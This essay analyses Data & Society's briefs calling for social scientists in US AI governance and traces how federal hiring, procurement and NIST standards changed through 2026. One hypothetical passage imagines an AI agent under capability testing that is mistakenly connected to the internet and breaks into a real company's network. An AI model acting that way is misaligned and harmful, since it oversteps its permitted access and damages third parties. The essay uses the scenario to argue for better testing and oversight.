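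The other crash killed the driver of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Investigators found that Autopilot, the car's driver assistance system, was not designed to recognize a truck crossing its path. It neither slowed the car nor warned the driver. Autopilot measured the driver's attention by his handling of the steering wheel, a poor measure because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation, which the car's design had allowed.

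Raji and Dobbe's account is closer to these reports than Oduro and Kneese's. They describe a "lack of adequate *safety* measures" and make clear that Uber's managers, not its operators, rarely used the monitoring function. But they also conclude that people's engagement with the safety features mattered more than how the features worked. Oduro and Kneese seem to have simplified this into a story of good technology and careless users.

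The accurate version supports their general argument better. Both companies used a person as the last safeguard and did too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, wrote that the Tesla crash showed what can happen when companies automate "because we can", without enough thought for "the human element". However, the relevant field is human factors, which draws on psychology and engineering, and the NTSB already had a human performance group on the Tesla investigation. The crashes give agencies a reason to employ people who study how humans use machines, but they have little to do with the humanities.

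### Do sociotechnical methods improve results?

Oduro and Kneese make a stronger claim that would matter a great deal to an agency with a limited budget. They write that, according to early research, "positive outcomes significantly increase" for affected communities, users and developers when AI projects include sociotechnical approaches. To support this, endnote 9 cites, without page numbers, a chapter by Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum that proposes a model for ethical analysis and design, Safiya Noble's book on how search engines reinforce racism, and Karen Levy's book on the surveillance of truck drivers.

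Judging by their subjects, these works analyze harms or offer ways of thinking about them. None sets out to compare AI projects that used sociotechnical methods with similar projects that didn't, which is the comparison needed to justify the word "significantly". Oduro and Kneese give no figures of their own. The results from Duke would have been more relevant, although they lack a comparison group. Until someone makes such a comparison, it is safer to say that these methods find problems that technical tests miss, and that finding them probably helps.

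Companies have paid for this expertise for decades and presumably got something for their money, which is some indirect evidence that it would be useful to governments. Xerox's research center in Palo Alto brought social scientists into product development in the late 1970s, and Oduro and Kneese list Intel, Microsoft Research, Apple, Google and Meta among later employers. But companies wanted much of this expertise to anticipate customers' needs, which is different from deciding whether a product should be allowed. Oduro and Kneese add that social scientists are often confined to ethics and responsibility teams with little support, so even these employers may not have valued them much as a check on the product.

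### Would they take posts from engineers?

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that governments urgently need more technical research and talent. They compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of AI research, and found that officials were relying on tools that didn't exist or didn't work well enough. For example, the EU and the US required developers to report on very large models, but couldn't verify whether a company was training one. Reuel and colleagues also cite 2017 data showing that less than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the US went into government, while over 65 percent went to the private sector.

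The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner support the case for hiring technical experts. Investigators learned that engineers at the aviation regulator hadn't fully understood the flight control software involved. The regulator had classed the software as low-risk, so it didn't examine it more closely. An ethnographer probably wouldn't have caught that mistake. The Boeing and Uber cases show that a regulator can fail for lack of either technical or social knowledge, but they don't show how an agency with ten vacancies should divide them between the two kinds of expert.

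The two positions are compatible in principle. Oduro and Kneese say they don't mean to devalue technical work, and Reuel and colleagues write that governance also needs the social sciences and public engagement. Much of the work requires different skills, since a sociologist can't design a chip that reports what it is computing. Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that government pays much less than industry, and if low pay keeps machine learning researchers away, turning down sociologists won't attract them.

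The two papers overlap on evaluation. Reuel and colleagues list methods for measuring AI's "downstream societal impacts" among their technical research topics, and Oduro and Kneese would want social scientists to lead that work. Both engineers and social scientists could be useful, but an agency with money for only one post should choose based on what its current staff can't do. Neither paper gives a count of the social scientists or engineers already working on AI in government.

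### Does the approach underrate dangerous capabilities?

A more serious objection is that people who look for harm in the setting around a model may pay too little attention to what the model itself can do. Data & Society's executive director gave critics some grounds for this objection at a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) urged Congress to start with harms that were already happening, such as biased medical treatment and false arrests. Haven saw no evidence that justified focusing primarily on a superintelligence beyond human control, or on a powerful machine that "finds and attacks vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure". Haven wrote that such scenarios belonged to "the realm of thought experiments and future-casting" and were not tractable problems of safety engineering.

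In the same statement, Haven did call a doomsday situation a risk, and recommended mandatory testing, human intervention and the option not to use a system. Haven argued that these measures would also help against new threats, including AI "hijacking critical infrastructure systems". The dispute is therefore mostly about priorities and whether methods developed for current harms will work on future ones.

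Data & Society and 20 other organizations made the same argument in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future* (2024), an 18 March 2024 letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They accepted that novel risks deserved "some attention", but not at the expense of existing harms, and asked NIST to apply a sociotechnical lens to both. In cybersecurity, for example, they said that testing a system for technical weaknesses matters, but the behavior of the people around it may matter as much or more. They also mentioned budget cuts at NIST and the hard choices that might follow. With less money, more work on present harms could well mean less on dangerous capabilities, even if the signatories wanted both.

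Two months later the Senate's working group on AI published its policy roadmap. The group had held nine forums, including the one Haven addressed, and heard from more than 150 experts (Miller and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, 2024). It proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defense (Roll Call, *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*, 2024). In Tech Policy Press, Chen wrote that the roadmap "fails because it ignores the sociotechnical dimensions of AI". The senators had already heard the case for considering those dimensions, so having more social scientists at the forums might not have changed the result.

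Suppose a developer is testing whether an AI agent can break into computer systems. The testers tell the agent it is in a simulation, but a setup mistake has connected it to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's network. The critics would be right that capability matters here, because a weaker model with the same access would do less damage or none. An agency would need people who can measure that capability before a developer connects the model to anything.

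But the briefs' point that failures arise around the model would also hold. A capability test could show that the agent was able to break in, but someone would also have to check the network connection and ask what would happen if the testers' assumption was wrong. Those are ordinary tasks in safety engineering, so at least this part of the danger looks easier to deal with than Haven thought. A security engineer might be the best person to do them, perhaps with help from someone who studies how organizations come to skip their own checks.

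## What did the briefs ask governments to do, and what came of it?

Oduro and Kneese asked the US government to change whom it hires to work on AI, what it requires of AI vendors, and who helps write its standards. Chen and Metcalf asked for some of the same changes and for bans on AI in whole areas of government. Federal agencies had begun work on several of these measures before the briefs appeared, and in 2025 the Trump administration ended or rewrote most of the programs involved. Given this timing, the briefs are unlikely to have caused the main federal decisions, though they may have affected details.

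### Three requests about expertise

Oduro and Kneese address each recommendation to a different group:

1. Agencies recruiting under the National AI Talent Surge, or under OMB's March 2024 memo on their use of AI, "must invest in humanities and social science experts". Some postings should require no technical expertise. Chief AI officers can also give priority to these fields' methods in their agencies' work.
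2. Agencies that buy AI should require vendors to use sociotechnical research and evaluation methods, and to demonstrate this when they compete for a contract.
3. Those who develop guidelines and standards for AI assessment, research and policy should include humanities and social science methods and expertise. Oduro and Kneese name NIST's US AI Safety Institute, AI auditing and research programs.

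The briefs don't specify a number of posts, a budget or a deadline, so an agency could hire one anthropologist and claim to have followed the recommendations. They are more specific about one kind of work. Citing NIST's guide to its risk framework, they recommend that people trained in participatory methods mediate between technical staff and the public.

The procurement request is weak because it would let vendors supply the evaluation, while Oduro and Kneese warn in the same brief that developers who audit their own systems may document only a narrow set of technical concerns. Someone at the agency would have to judge whether the vendor's interviews were good enough, so the second recommendation depends on the first.

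A vendor also can't study how an agency's staff use a product before the staff have it, and at Duke much of the important work was particular to that hospital. A contract that included paid fieldwork after installation would fit the brief's argument better than a study submitted with the bid.

### Nine requests, some of them for bans

Chen and Metcalf address their companion to policymakers in general, and group its recommendations under the explainer's three questions.

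| Question | What policymakers should do |
|---|---|
| What systems surround the technology? | Add continuing evaluations of AI in use to audits of its technical effectiveness. Fund research on its economic, environmental, social and political effects. Include scholars trained in the empirical study of social dynamics in the "AI workforce". |
| What problem can it actually solve? | Stop using AI that fails to show real-world effectiveness. Prohibit it in sectors where the stakes are too high, such as public benefits decisions and the criminal legal system. Require human recourse or appeal when systems fail. |
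| What power inequalities are at play? | Give workers more say over workplace technology, partly by restricting surveillance and unlawful interference with organizing. Limit data collection, with prohibitions in high-risk cases such as mass biometric surveillance. Require transparency and explainability. |

An agency head could do most of what Oduro and Kneese ask for with existing powers and a larger budget. Chen and Metcalf want a ban on AI in the courts "regardless of technical accuracy", which would usually require legislation. They describe the sociotechnical approach as an empirical method, but their call for a ban is a different kind of claim, because no improvement in the model could overturn it.

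There is a reasonable case for such a ban, because a family wrongly cut off from benefits may go hungry while it appeals, however low the overall error rate. But caseworkers and judges make mistakes too, and Chen and Metcalf don't compare AI with the human decisions it would replace. Their wording also seems to cover a program that approves clear-cut claims and sends the rest to a caseworker, though such a program might harm applicants very little.

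The federal government chose safeguards instead. In the March 2024 memo, OMB presumed that using AI to decide on benefits, and many uses of it in law enforcement, could affect people's rights. Agencies could still use AI for these purposes if they tested it, looked for discrimination and, where practicable, gave people a way to appeal. They generally had to stop using systems that didn't comply. Federal policy therefore partly covered the companion's requests for human recourse and an end to ineffective systems before Chen and Metcalf published them.

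### Hiring

NTIA asked for sociotechnical staff two months before Oduro and Kneese did. Its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) made eight recommendations after staff had read more than 1,440 public comments. One recommendation listed eight investments, including datasets, computing power, access to AI systems and federal personnel with sociotechnical expertise. Oduro and Kneese made the need for such personnel the main subject of a brief.

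The Talent Surge hired around 250 people in its first year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. It is unclear how many were social scientists, because the AI and Tech Talent Task Force didn't sort its early count by field. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) counts 318 federal jobs in 2024 that specified AI capabilities, but it covers only technical jobs and so would exclude historians. Even with a count by discipline, it would be hard to credit the brief for the hiring of social scientists, because the task force had already put sociologists on its recruiting list in April.

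The emphasis in hiring stayed technical after the brief appeared. By November 2024 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had issued guidance on qualifications and assessments for AI positions. Its summary of that work describes a working group on hiring people with "AI and other technical skills" (OPM, 2024). The task force had also suggested borrowing more staff from universities and nonprofits. An ethnographer could have joined the government this way, but the task force described the people it wanted as technical experts.

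President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had launched the Talent Surge, on 20 January 2025. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, a TIME article (Bennett, 2025), cites former officials who said that most of the people hired through the program soon lost their jobs. According to the article, the new hires had been using AI to shorten Social Security waits, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. Those projects applied AI more than they studied its effects on people, although a magazine would be likely to choose examples its readers could picture.

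Brookings explains that many of the recent hires were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation when the mass firings began in February 2025. The administration also closed 18F, a small digital services agency, and turned the US Digital Service into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led for its first months. By March 2026 the government had fired, laid off or bought out more than 387,000 employees and hired roughly 123,000, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. These figures don't show that the administration singled out social scientists, and probation depends on how long someone has been in a job, whatever their degree.

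OPM then launched a replacement, the US Tech Force, which recruits technologists for two years and gets help from private companies to train them. By mid-November 2026 it had brought in about 500 engineers, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that Kupor, OPM's director, has also talked of tracks for particular departments. A track for a health or benefits agency could in principle include people who study patients or claimants, but both articles describe the recruits so far as engineers.

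An agency that wanted a sociologist through this program would have to work within OPM's selection rules. The Department of Commerce (2026), which includes NIST and NTIA, said in March that it identifies projects and appoints the fellows, while OPM runs recruitment and the framework for assessing candidates.

Two of the Talent Surge's older routes, the US Digital Corps and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, survived. The Digital Corps graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), and the GSA, which runs the Fellows program, presented that program's 2026 class as "top technology talent". In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least a third of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting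 at the center*). Whether or not the briefs had any effect in 2024, federal hiring in 2026 was still organized around technologists.

There is now more of the work that Oduro and Kneese wanted social scientists to do. Brookings found that 41 federal agencies reported uses of AI in 2025, up from 21 in 2023. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists 166 uses for health and medical services in its inventory, and the Department of Health and Human Services lists 89. Like the Duke program, some of these probably depend on how staff respond to them.

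### Procurement

Oduro and Kneese adapted their procurement request from NTIA's report, which they quote. In it, Goodman recommended that federal suppliers, contractors and grantees adopt sound practices for governing AI, and expected this could spread them through the rest of the economy. Oduro and Kneese kept this reasoning and added the requirement for sociotechnical evaluation.

OMB issued its first full set of rules for buying AI, memo M-24-18, in September 2024. In it, OMB told agencies to get enough information from vendors to manage the risks covered by the March memo, and to involve officials from several specialties in buying decisions. The memo didn't make a sociotechnical evaluation a condition of sale. Executive Order 14110 had already required OMB to act on contracts within 180 days of the March memo, and OMB issued M-24-18 on the 180th day, so the timing doesn't show that the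 brief contributed.

Both memos lasted about a year or less. In April 2025 OMB replaced them with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. The new purchasing memo focused on competition, American-made AI, control of government data and avoiding dependence on a single vendor. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The government was willing to use its buying power to influence how companies build AI, as Oduro and Kneese had hoped, but for a different purpose.

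The rules on use kept more of the original approach. Under M-25-21, agencies still had to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its impact, keep monitoring it and provide a way to appeal, and they were to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. Social scientists could do much of this work, but the memo didn't require agencies to assign it to them.

The 2024 rules also drew an objection based on Data & Society's own premise. Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Lost in (Machine) Translation*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that the March memo gave most agencies with AI systems 15 new requirements to check off and kept them from considering context. The memo covered live machine translation that informs an agency's decision when no competent interpreter is present, although sometimes the alternative is no translation. After Hurricane María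 in 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency didn't have enough Spanish speakers in Puerto Rico, and Spanish-speaking residents received disproportionately less help.

Mittelsteadt doesn't identify an agency that gave up a translation tool because of the memo, and the emergencies he describes happened years before it. The memo also let a chief AI officer waive a requirement that would increase risk. Still, his criticism is a useful warning about the procurement request, because a sociotechnical evaluation could easily become a sixteenth item to check off, especially at an agency where nobody can tell a careful study from a poor one. He wants OMB to coordinate and advise while the offices closest to the work manage the risks. Those offices would need staff who can study how a tool is working, so his proposal could support Oduro and Kneese's case for hiring.

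### Standards and research

NIST came closest to doing what the briefs recommended. On 28 May 2024, thirteen days after Oduro and Kneese published, it announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program to evaluate AI systems by testing the model, having people try to make it misbehave, and observing people using it under ordinary conditions. The last method is close to the "human interaction" layer that Weidinger and colleagues had found evaluators neglecting. NIST chose low-stakes tasks for the pilot, such as planning meals and discussing television shows without spoilers. These are sensible for trying out a method, but they provide little evidence of how a benefits office or an emergency room would use AI.

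NIST could hardly have designed ARIA in thirteen days, so the brief didn't cause it. Data & Society's earlier submissions might have had some influence, but NIST considered AI sociotechnical before the institute wrote to it. It is also unclear whether Data & Society influenced the generative AI companion to NIST's risk framework, on which it had commented in February 2024. The final version, in July, discussed participatory methods and field testing, but NIST had released a draft in April, before the briefs.

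The Safety Institute, which Oduro and Kneese named in their third recommendation, turned to other priorities. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit emphasized demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the assessment of foreign AI systems. In January 2026 the center asked the public how to secure AI agents, an important question but mostly one for security engineers.

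The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The plan didn't recommend dropping the idea that AI is sociotechnical, so a revised framework could keep that idea but omit some of the subjects that a social scientist would want to study.

### Would more experts change decisions?

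Even a successful hiring drive might have changed few decisions, and Oduro returned to this problem after the brief. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) reject the common advice that researchers should simply "translate" their findings for policymakers. They use two case studies to argue that meaningful relationships are also key to getting sociotechnical research into AI governance.

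This is plausible, since an official is more likely to call a researcher she already trusts when a decision is due. But two cases can't show how often relationships are enough. It would help to know about researchers who were close to officials and still failed to persuade them.

The argument also favors work Data & Society already does. Three of the four authors were at the institute, which runs a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and government leaders, described in Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*. The fourth, Erie Meyer, sits on the network's steering committee and was chief technologist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Meyer says on the network's page that access to top researchers made a "night and day" difference. This is some evidence that a senior official found the contacts useful, but Meyer doesn't name a decision that they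 changed.

The finding partly supports the hiring request, because employing a social scientist is one way to build a lasting relationship, and that person would hear about a decision before it was final. But an outside network can provide some of the same advice without a federal post, and it would survive a round of layoffs. Its usefulness still depends on having someone inside the agency to call, so the government probably lost contacts as well as skills when staff left in 2025.

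Hiring experts also raises the question of what they would do. Six months before the briefs, Chen (2023) warned in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that "AI safety" could shrink reform to "a routine of technical auditing, evaluation, and risk mitigation". Chen drew on political scientist Naomi Murakawa's work on the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this promise made lawful police violence seem legitimate, and reformers ended up improving police procedure instead of challenging the system. Chen feared that critics of AI would likewise be left to check how well companies collect data and direct labor, unable to challenge whether they should.

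Oduro and Kneese's recommendations are open to this objection. Adding sociologists to audits, vendor evaluations and the Safety Institute would probably improve all three, but the same people would mostly still decide whether to use AI. The companion's bans and limits on data collection are closer to what Chen wanted in 2023. The choice is less stark than the policing analogy suggests, though, because Chen and Metcalf want agencies to discontinue AI that doesn't work in practice, and an agency would need a competent evaluation to identify those systems. The federal government later moved away from the word "safety", but that didn't bring the structural reforms back either.

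The institute now works at the federal and state levels. Data & Society says its policy team wants "structural solutions, not technological tweaks", and according to Oduro's staff profile, she leads its engagement with the states. The network's partners include governors' offices, legislators and representatives of state attorneys general. States may be a better audience for the companion than the federal government was, because they administer Medicaid and run most of the country's criminal courts. A state legislature could therefore ban AI in many of the decisions Chen and Metcalf had in mind, or require an agency to study a system in use before relying on it.
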